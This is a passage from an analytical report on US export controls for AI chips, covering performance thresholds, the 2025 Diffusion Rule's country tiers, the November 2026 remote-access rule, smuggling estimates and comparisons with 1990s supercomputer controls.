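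Apple's Power Mac G4 was in a similar position in 1999, when its processor exceeded a limit meant for supercomputers. The government raised that limit within months. It has not raised the AI chip limit, and the RTX 5090 is now 40 percent above it. But gaming cards are improving more slowly than data-center chips. The TPP of Nvidia's best gaming card doubled about every 2.8 years between 2020 and 2025. The next card down, the $999 RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, which would have to rise by a third to exceed the limit.

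### Why the 4,800 limit stayed in place

In the 1990s officials raised a limit when they thought they could no longer control the computers below it. The AI chip limits have a different purpose. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed limit can still serve that purpose after American chips pass it because, if the controls work, China stays at the limit while the best American chips keep improving.

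The limit can still become obsolete if chips above it become too common to track, or if China can get them elsewhere. Gaming cards are an early case of the first problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that the H200 is only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C, the best AI chip made by the Chinese company Huawei. But they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent by 2027. By the old test of foreign availability, Huawei's chip was roughly comparable, but its supply was far too small.

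The January 2026 rule complicates the contrast with the 1990s. Data-center chips rated at 4,800 or more still need a license regardless of density, but those below 21,000 might now get one, while those above it almost certainly will not. If the original limit of 4,800 had grown by 62 percent a year, it would have reached about 23,000 by that month. So the government raised one limit at roughly the pace of the chips and left the other unchanged. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a reason that would also have fit any of the increases between 1999 and 2002: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology".

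Officials allowed sales of the H200, a chip well behind the best American one, under conditions meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. They did not, however, argue that the H200 had become too common to control.

The 4,800 and 21,000 limits both appear to be in force in December 2026. The January rule did not change the list of controlled chips, and an interim rule that took effect on November 19 still uses the category that contains the 4,800 limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The interim rule added controls on data centers abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and on chips going to several more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains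 that customers can increasingly use advanced American chips without importing them. Senator Bennett had raised the same problem in 2001.

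## Country tiers for AI chips, 2023–2026

The October 2022 rule required a license for AI chips going to China and to certain companies on the Entity List. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three existing lists that cover national security concerns, missile programs and US arms embargoes, respectively. The lists cover several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS exempted countries that were also on one of two lists of closer partners, so chips could still go to Israel without a license.

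The 2023 rule also required a license to ship chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company took delivery. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer have chips sent to a subsidiary in Singapore without a license. This requirement worked only if the exporter knew who owned the buyer. By January 2025 BIS was citing credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls.

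A week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement to the whole world. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile armed forces and intelligence services. With the new rule, BIS wanted only countries it trusted to host the large clusters of chips needed to train the most advanced AI models.

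### Three groups of countries

The rule divided the world into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the members of the embargoed group.

| Group | Members | Large orders of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No license, if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions |
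| Middle | Everywhere else | License, normally granted up to a national cap and refused above it |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, plus Macau | License, normally refused |

A buyer in a favored country could skip the license only if its headquarters and parent company were also in the favored group or the United States. A Polish company's German subsidiary, for example, did not qualify. The buyer also had to promise not to resell the chips to companies from outside the group, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models at the time.

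Buyers in the middle group had several ways around the national cap:

- Small orders needed no license. One buyer could receive chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million each year if they came directly from the exporter and not through a distributor.
- Private companies could import chips in order to develop or manufacture products, but not to train models.
- A company that met strict security standards could become a "validated end user" with its own quota in each country. The company quotas were separate from the national caps, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
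- A government could have its country's cap doubled by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

Companies from the United States and the favored group could apply for a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. They could put at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the favored countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

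The rule was the first to require a license to export an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The requirement covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS excluded published models because it thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

### The caps in H100 equivalents

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the national cap of 790 million TPP equaled about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000/15,800). Perkins Coie arrived at the same figure. The table converts the other allowances in the same way.

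| Allowance | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a middle country, per year, without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One middle country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country after its government gives assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one middle country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

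A country could have received more chips than its national cap. BIS counted only licensed chips toward the cap, so small orders apparently did not count, and ten buyers who each used the full small-order allowance for three years would together have exceeded it. By 2027 a single validated company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as all the buyers who needed licenses combined. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is also more than Malaysia's cap.

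Fifty thousand H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days at their theoretical peak, or in perhaps two months at the speeds companies reach in practice. So a middle country could have trained a model at the rule's threshold if it had put its whole allowance into one project. BIS accepted this to some extent. It wanted these countries to be able to develop all but the most advanced models, and it expected the leading developers to be using far larger clusters soon.

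Every country in the middle group had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could have imported no more H100s than Liechtenstein, with about 40,000. The cap amounted to more than one H100 per person in Liechtenstein. Like the 1996 tiers, the caps BIS set were not based on what a country might do with the hardware.

The caps improved on the old computer limits in one way, because they applied to total performance. A limit on each machine's performance becomes obsolete when ordinary machines reach it, whereas faster chips only use up a total cap sooner. The national cap, for example, would have covered only about 14,000 of Nvidia's B300s. BIS also scheduled the company quotas to grow eightfold in two years, aiming to keep them about a year behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need, but it fixed the national cap until the end of 2027.

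### Placements in 1996 and 2025

The table's last column shows what a local buyer has needed since November 19, 2026, when a new rule replaced the three groups. It leaves out buyers owned by companies from embargoed countries.

| Country | Computer tier, 1996 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | AI chips since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | Middle | No license |
| Mexico | 1 | Middle | No license |
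| Poland | 2 | Middle | No license |
| Singapore | 2 | Middle | License |
| Brazil | 2 | Middle | License |
| South Korea | 2 | Favored | No license |
| Somalia | 2 | Embargoed | License, normally refused |
| Israel | 3 | Middle | No license |
| India | 3 | Middle | No license |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | Middle | License |

Switzerland, Poland and Israel were in three different tiers under the 1996 supercomputer export rules, but the 2025 AI chip rules put all three in the middle group. Israel and India no longer shared a group with China. Switzerland and Mexico, which had faced no limit on computers, now faced a cap on AI chips.

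BIS gave two tests for the favored group. A government had to have measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain how any country had done on these tests, and the second is vague enough to support almost any result.

Alliance membership did not determine which countries were favored in 2025. Poland had risen to computer tier 1 in 1999, just after it joined NATO, but it was not among the favored partners. Ireland, which has never joined NATO, was among them, perhaps because American companies have many data centers there. South Korea and Taiwan, both in tier 2 in 1996, may owe their places to their chip industries, since Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

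The placements also split the European Union, putting ten of its 27 members in the favored group and 17 in the middle one, even though goods move between member countries without customs checks. A Polish company would have needed American permission for a large cluster, while a German competitor would not.

### Arguments for and against the tiers

The most concrete argument concerned smuggling. If only exports to some countries need licenses, a Chinese buyer can set up a subsidiary in an exempt country. A worldwide requirement leaves no country exempt and lets the government see where large numbers of chips are going. BIS maintained that some risk existed even in an allied country with good export controls of its own.

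This is a good argument for making exporters report their sales everywhere, but a weaker one for capping sales to Switzerland. A cap doesn't prevent the smuggling of chips sold within it, and 50,000 H100s would be very valuable to a smuggler. The caps depended more on BIS's other argument, that where the largest clusters are built matters in itself. The American government has more difficulty protecting a cluster abroad, and stolen model weights can be sent anywhere in moments. BIS also hoped to learn about the risks of each generation of models before the means of training them spread.

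BIS did not want to cut the middle countries off from AI. Their companies could use American models over the internet without any new restriction, and the rule allowed them enough chips for most other purposes. But the middle countries still had to depend on foreign companies for the best models, which was much of what their governments disliked.

American partners, allies and the industry protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The commercial objection was that countries with caps would look for other suppliers, above all in China. The Trump administration made this concern part of its policy in July 2025 with an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) that set up a program to export complete American AI systems and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from adversaries. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the Washington research institute IAPS, describes the program as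 in some ways an alternative to the Diffusion Rule, but focused entirely on promotion. A country that buys American chips as part of such a package would also commit to running American models on them.

In the short run, the danger of losing customers to China was probably small. Huawei was making far too few chips in 2025 to replace Nvidia and had plenty of customers at home. A country that reached its cap could not have bought another 50,000 comparable chips from China, so it would have had to wait, negotiate or rent computing power. The danger is greater over ten years, because a government that expects to be rationed has a reason to support another supplier before it needs one.

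### The rule's long withdrawal

Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. Shortly before then, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to repeal it formally and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The repeal took another eighteen months. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, shows that the exception for favored partners was still in the code in August 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, particularly the parts that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. An exporter who read the worldwide license requirement in the regulations could learn only from an announcement that it was safe to ignore.

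Meanwhile the administration dealt with important buyers one at a time. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, it announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That November it approved the sale of Nvidia's newest chips to one company in each country, up to 35,000 chips each. If these were B300s, each company's full allotment would have a total TPP of about 1.96 billion, about two and a half times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country.

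In March 2026, news reports described a draft plan that would have brought back worldwide licensing. But the rule that appeared in November deleted the worldwide requirement and named five countries instead.

### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and restored the license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It kept a few parts of the old rule, such as the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of US controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

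The new rule uses the term "SI" (super intelligence) chips for the same chips that earlier rules called AI chips. An executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* had required the change in wording.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

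The rule followed a smuggling scandal. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, had allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said it was cooperating with American inspections. Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary and found empty server racks, which suggests that the chips had never been installed. The rule came out days after reports of ties between Megaspeed and Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. The alleged method resembled the one used to move a single Sun server to Changsha through Hong Kong in 1997.

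Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule sets no national cap. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

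#### Chips that a customer never receives

A Chinese company can train a model without owning chips by renting time on them in another country's data center and sending its data over the internet. The older controls dealt mainly with deliveries, and the Diffusion Rule had covered rental partly through the promises it required of buyers in favored countries.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license for any data center in the world if it knows that the center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer in Malaysia import each year without a license.

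Even at their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is far below what a company would need to train a leading model in a reasonable time. It is probably this low because a customer could otherwise rent moderate amounts from several operators and combine them. The rule also adds up the chips in data centers that are linked to work as one, whereas the MTOPS rules had forbidden adding up computers on a network. A company that rents 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites would apparently stay below the threshold, but it would have trouble using them together for one training run.

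The requirement also applies when a data center changes customers after receiving its chips. Centers that already served such companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Enforcement depends on what exporters and data centers know about their customers, as computer sales to tier 3 countries did after 1996. Under the rule, they are supposed to check who directly or indirectly owns each customer. Even a careful check could miss a Chinese company that rents through several intermediaries, and an operator can more easily see how many chips a customer is using than who is ultimately paying. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals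 were legal could be challenged, so operators may dispute what the law required of them before November.

### Does the rule rank countries again?

The November rule still treats countries differently, though it has no numbered tiers. Buyers in Poland or Mexico normally need no license, buyers in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia need one, and buyers in Iran or North Korea would almost certainly be refused one. China is a special case because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications for chips such as the H200 individually since January 2026. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower "status in the U.S. export control regime", which implies that the regime ranks countries.

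The new rule still ranks countries, but more loosely than the Diffusion Rule, which limited every country outside a trusted group. The new rule restricts only a list of distrusted countries, much as the computer rules have done since tier 2 disappeared in January 2001. This avoids offending Switzerland but restores the weakness that BIS described in 2025. A smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult can try an unlisted country, and the government can add that country only after it notices the smuggling.

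The ranking is also separate from the older one for computers. Singapore and Brazil are in computer tier 1, so an exporter can send either country a conventional supercomputer of any speed under the computer license exception. The exporter still needs a license to send a single advanced AI chip to a local company in either country.

The owner's nationality now matters nearly as much as the location. An American company can install Nvidia chips in a data center in the Malaysian state of Johor without a license, while a Malaysian or German company needs one to do the same. A Chinese company needs a license even in Paris. This distinction fits the stated purpose, because the government can more easily investigate and punish an American owner. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, as the Diffusion Rule would have done.

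### Reactions in Southeast Asia

None of the four Southeast Asian governments refused to cooperate. According to Ang, Singapore defended its reputation, said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to break other countries' laws, and began discussing the details with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a hub for shipping American chips to China and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. An executive of Digital Realty, an American data center company, pointed out that the rule is still interim, and the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

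Malaysia had the most to lose, having attracted almost $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects that rely on Chinese customers are now at risk. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

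The Malaysian government's position shifted over about three weeks. On November 13 it said it was checking with customs officials whether imported chips had been re-exported. On November 18 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply. He was also seeking clarification from Washington and planned to notify 117 approved projects once the requirements were official, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

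By December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. American companies are exempt from the license requirement for Malaysia, so he was rejecting the part of the rule that matters most. Malaysia has little power to overrule that part, because the American government can still block chip shipments. On December 6 Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control for now and assigned two ministers to assess the effects, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

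## What the 1990s record predicts for AI chip rules

The AI chip rules have been in force for more than four years, longer than the first computer limits lasted before the government raised them. That is long enough to test six predictions drawn from the 1990s record.

### A fixed limit falls behind ordinary products

An ordinary Apple desktop passed the 2,000 MTOPS limit less than four years after the 1996 rule. The 4,800 limit for AI chips has lasted better. Data-center chips were above it from the start, but among the chips that people buy for their homes, only the top gaming cards have passed it. So consumer chips have begun to pass the limit, as predicted, but more slowly than expected.

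Officials have also kept the 4,800 limit to widen the American lead, instead of raising it as usual, as they did with the computer limits in 1999.

### Revisions come late and in bursts

The 1996 computer limits did not change until 1999, then rose five times in quick succession. The AI chip rules had one large revision in 2023 and another in 2024. Then, between January and August 2025, the government issued the Diffusion Rule, dropped it, blocked the H20 and allowed it again. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's comparison of today's controls with CoCom, quotes the analyst Gregory Allen as saying that Chinese buyers look for loopholes every day, while the American government has shown that it can manage "one update per year".

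These delays let many chips through. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s were sold to China before the 2023 rule stopped them, and nearly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the combined number of A800s and H800s at 790,000, more than three times as many, so even the number of chips sold legally is uncertain.

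From 1999 to 2002, the United States only raised the MTOPS thresholds, but it has both tightened and loosened the AI chip rules. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it let H20 sales resume in 2025, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. The MTOPS record does not help predict revisions made in exchange for concessions.

### Buyers combine permitted parts

In 2000 engineers had to work out how to make a supercomputer from PCs. AI developers already train their models on thousands of linked chips, so a developer limited to weaker chips mostly needs more of them. China's H20s together had the calculating speed of about 224,000 H100s. That is more than twice the 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis, CSIS's example of a leading American training site, although the H20s were spread among many buyers. The prediction that developers would make up for weaker chips by using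 more of them came true almost at once. Officials had partly expected this when they added the performance density limit in 2023.

### Goods leak through favorably ranked countries

The Sun server that reached Changsha through Hong Kong was a single machine. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

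The estimate combines two methods. One starts from alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the volume each handles. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents. The closeness of these results is only mildly reassuring, because both methods depend on guesses. For instance, the researchers assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, but thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

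Customs records support the view that restricted AI chips are reaching China through other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but they argue that an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit fits only AI hardware. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is very roughly 750,000 to a million chips, if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling.

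Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source of these chips. If they are right, no ranking of foreign countries could have cut off that source.

The timing suggests that smuggling grew because the legal route closed. Allen testified to Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the bureau put export controls on the A800 and H800. By early 2024, large operations were smuggling H100s.

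### Tiers merge or change shape

Tier 2 of the computer controls lasted five years before the government merged it into tier 1. The Diffusion Rule's three country groups never took effect in practice, and the November 2026 rule replaced them with a list of named countries. The 1990s record correctly predicted that the chip tiers would not last, but they ended much sooner than it suggested.

The AI chip rules are likely to change again. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the repeal left the underlying legal authority intact, so a later administration could bring the tiers back by regulation. In 1997 Congress fixed five countries in tier 3 of the supercomputer controls by law, but no comparable law fixes a country's place in the AI chip rules.

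### Control moves from the machine to the user

As the computer limits rose, the government relied more on rules about particular buyers, such as the 2003 rule on military users of processors and the 2015 listing of four supercomputer centers. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power goes further. Nvidia had begun to tighten rentals shortly before that rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

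The government has also applied export controls to AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a letter required Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company restored access within weeks.

In the 1990s, the US government replaced limits on machines with rules about users. For AI chips, it has added rules about users but kept most of the limits, so exporters and data centers now have to comply with both.

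### The case that controls will fail again

In an essay for CEPA, a research institute, James Lewis argues that buyers got around the MTOPS threshold by combining weaker chips, that faster chips forced officials to keep updating it, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects AI chip controls to have the same result.

Lewis adds several cases outside computing. When the United States blocked exports to China of satellites with American parts, including European-built ones, the European Union subsidized replacement suppliers. Foreign manufacturers then advertised their satellites as free of American rules. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed its own, which now compete with American ones. India's Param supercomputer, developed after the United States refused to sell India a Cray, would fit his list well.

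Lewis mentions an exception to this pattern that may matter more than the examples. Controls on jet engine components had some success because they protected the knowledge of how to make the components. Advanced chips are similar, since their designs are hard to copy and very few companies know how to manufacture them.

Lind and Mastanduno challenge the best historical evidence for controls, the Soviet Union's technological backwardness, by arguing that the Soviets obtained much of what CoCom denied them. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. The Soviets lagged because their economy could not use what it acquired. For example, managers of one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both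 hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

China has no such handicap. Its companies adopted foreign solar and battery technology and came to dominate both markets. US allies also have more trade to lose than they did under CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

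This is a strong argument against expecting controls to cripple China, but a weaker one against expecting them to delay it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also cites a 1978 estimate, by the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls, that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of about two to five years. The official had reason to overstate their effect, but even two years is a long time in AI.

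The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, is more concerned with American companies. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that these companies need foreign revenue to pay for the next generation of chips, as Reinsch argued about computers in 1998. Huawei lost access to its Taiwanese manufacturer but took only two years to produce a slightly better chip in China. Analysts expected its next chip to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

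ITIF is less convincing when it calls the H20 comparable to the H100, since the H20 calculates only about 15 percent as fast. It also blames the controls for accelerating China's drive for self-sufficiency, but by its own account the Chinese government set up a large chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the view that China was pursuing independence long before October 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese chips, but they did not create the self-sufficiency policy.

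ITIF does support controls on the machines that make advanced chips: "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." This fits poorly with the rest of its argument, because if those controls work, Chinese chipmakers will struggle to supply the customers that Nvidia loses.

### Why AI chips may be easier to control

A common reason to reject the comparison with the 1990s is that only a few companies design AI chips and mainly one, in Taiwan, manufactures the best of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this concentration makes governing AI through hardware practical, but that the opportunity is shrinking as manufacturing spreads.

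This alone is not a large difference, because Intel also dominated its market in the 1990s and American companies made almost all the fast computers sold abroad. But Intel sold through more than 50,000 dealers to anyone who wanted a PC. Most data-center chips go to a much smaller number of cloud companies and AI developers, who need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. By the standards used in 1995, AI chips are easier to control than PCs because they have fewer sales channels, but harder to control because they are smaller. A PC worth a few thousand dollars took up a desk, while a $25,000 chip fits in a hand.

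A better argument is the number of computers or chips that a serious user needs. In 1998 Reinsch thought a weapons program might need only four, five or ten computers. CSIS reports that training a leading AI model took about 25,000 chips in 2023 and may take millions by 2030. A control that stops 90 percent of shipments barely hinders a buyer who needs five computers, but it severely hinders one who needs a million chips.

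CSIS, which in 2001 recommended ending the controls on computers, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. It thought China could still match the largest American training clusters of the time by combining modified, smuggled and Chinese chips. It expected this approach to fail once a single cluster needed millions of chips. On that view, the controls would have most of their effect years after critics had declared them a failure.

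The value of computing power also depends more on what rivals have for AI than it did for the military tasks of the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues could identify the minimum performance each military task required. An engineer with a 21,000 MTOPS machine could simulate the sound around a submarine, even if America had a faster one. In AI, a developer with ten times the computing power can usually train a better model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that developers with more computing power will stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones.

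This justifies a fixed limit on chips only for some purposes. Many military uses of AI still require a minimum amount of computing power, much like the submarine simulation. A model good enough to recognize vehicles in satellite photographs will still be able to do so however good American models become. The October 2022 rule cited both uses like this and the need to stay ahead of rivals, but a lead in computing power addresses only the need to stay ahead.

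Aarne and Petrie also defend the thresholds. They concede that any technical limit is imperfect but argue that the October 2023 revision covered the right chips, since buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. That is too generous to the revision, which did not cover the H20, a chip Nvidia sold legally to China until 2025.

### Chinese chips, rented chips and better algorithms

The arguments about quantity depend on how much computing power China can get. ChinaTalk made separate estimates for each source, in H100 equivalents.

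| Source | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A second ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same figure by working backward from the needs of Chinese AI models. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, roughly in line with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

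Both sides can cite these numbers. China has a great deal of computing power despite the controls, but more than two-thirds of it comes from imported, smuggled or rented chips. The United States certainly can't end all smuggling and renting, but if it could, China would lose about half of its total.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk warns that nobody outside has confirmed how well these chips perform in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Chinese developers can train models on these chips at extra cost, but they prefer Western chips when they can get them.

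GAO would probably have concluded, as it did about Fujitsu and the Galaxy, that foreign machines do not yet displace American sales on a significant scale. But Chinese production is growing from a much larger base than the Galaxy's.

Renting is a more serious problem for the controls, because it was the largest source in the table and was mostly legal until November 2026. The chips used in a training run have to be close to one another, but the developer can send instructions from anywhere, so ChinaTalk's suspicion that the distance to data centers in Southeast Asia made rented chips unsuitable for large training runs is doubtful. The November rule could therefore matter more than any change to the performance limits. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list, and that data centers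 with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

The effect of better algorithms is harder to express as a number of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls no longer suit a technology that improves through efficient software. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals. Efficient software lowers the computing power needed for a given ability, so it weakens controls meant to deny China that ability. But as with Tencent's model, it does much less to close a gap between competitors who can all use the same methods.

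### The cost of matching a restricted cluster

In 2000, Livermore estimated that linking PCs into a cluster added 10 to 30 percent to their cost. A similar calculation for AI chips shows how much more the controls cost a legal buyer.

Suppose a Chinese company in early 2025 wanted the calculating speed of 10,000 H100s but could legally buy only H20s. It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the speed of one H100. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI reports that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which is about $12,000 each based on ChinaTalk's count of the chips.

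| Way to get the speed of 10,000 H100s | Chips needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at the ordinary price | 10,000 | $250 million |
| H20s, bought legally | 67,000 | $805 million |
| Smuggled chips, mostly B200s | 5,500 | $227 million |

The legal buyer pays $555 million extra, or 222 percent, before paying to connect and house almost seven times as many chips. The electricity bill also rises. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and an H20 up to 400, so the chips alone need up to 27 megawatts instead of 7.

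This extra cost is far above Livermore's 10 to 30 percent, and the real difference may be larger. Ordinary PCs were a cheap way to buy computing power in 2000, so a cluster of them often cost less than the supercomputer it replaced, even if it was less efficient. The H20, by contrast, was an expensive way to buy calculating speed, so the clusters of 2000 do not by themselves prove that performance limits cannot work.

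The result is reversed for a company that wants to run models instead of training them. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work because of its fast memory, and the permitted chip cost half as much. The limit on calculating speed made it much more expensive for Chinese companies to train models but did little to stop them from selling AI services.

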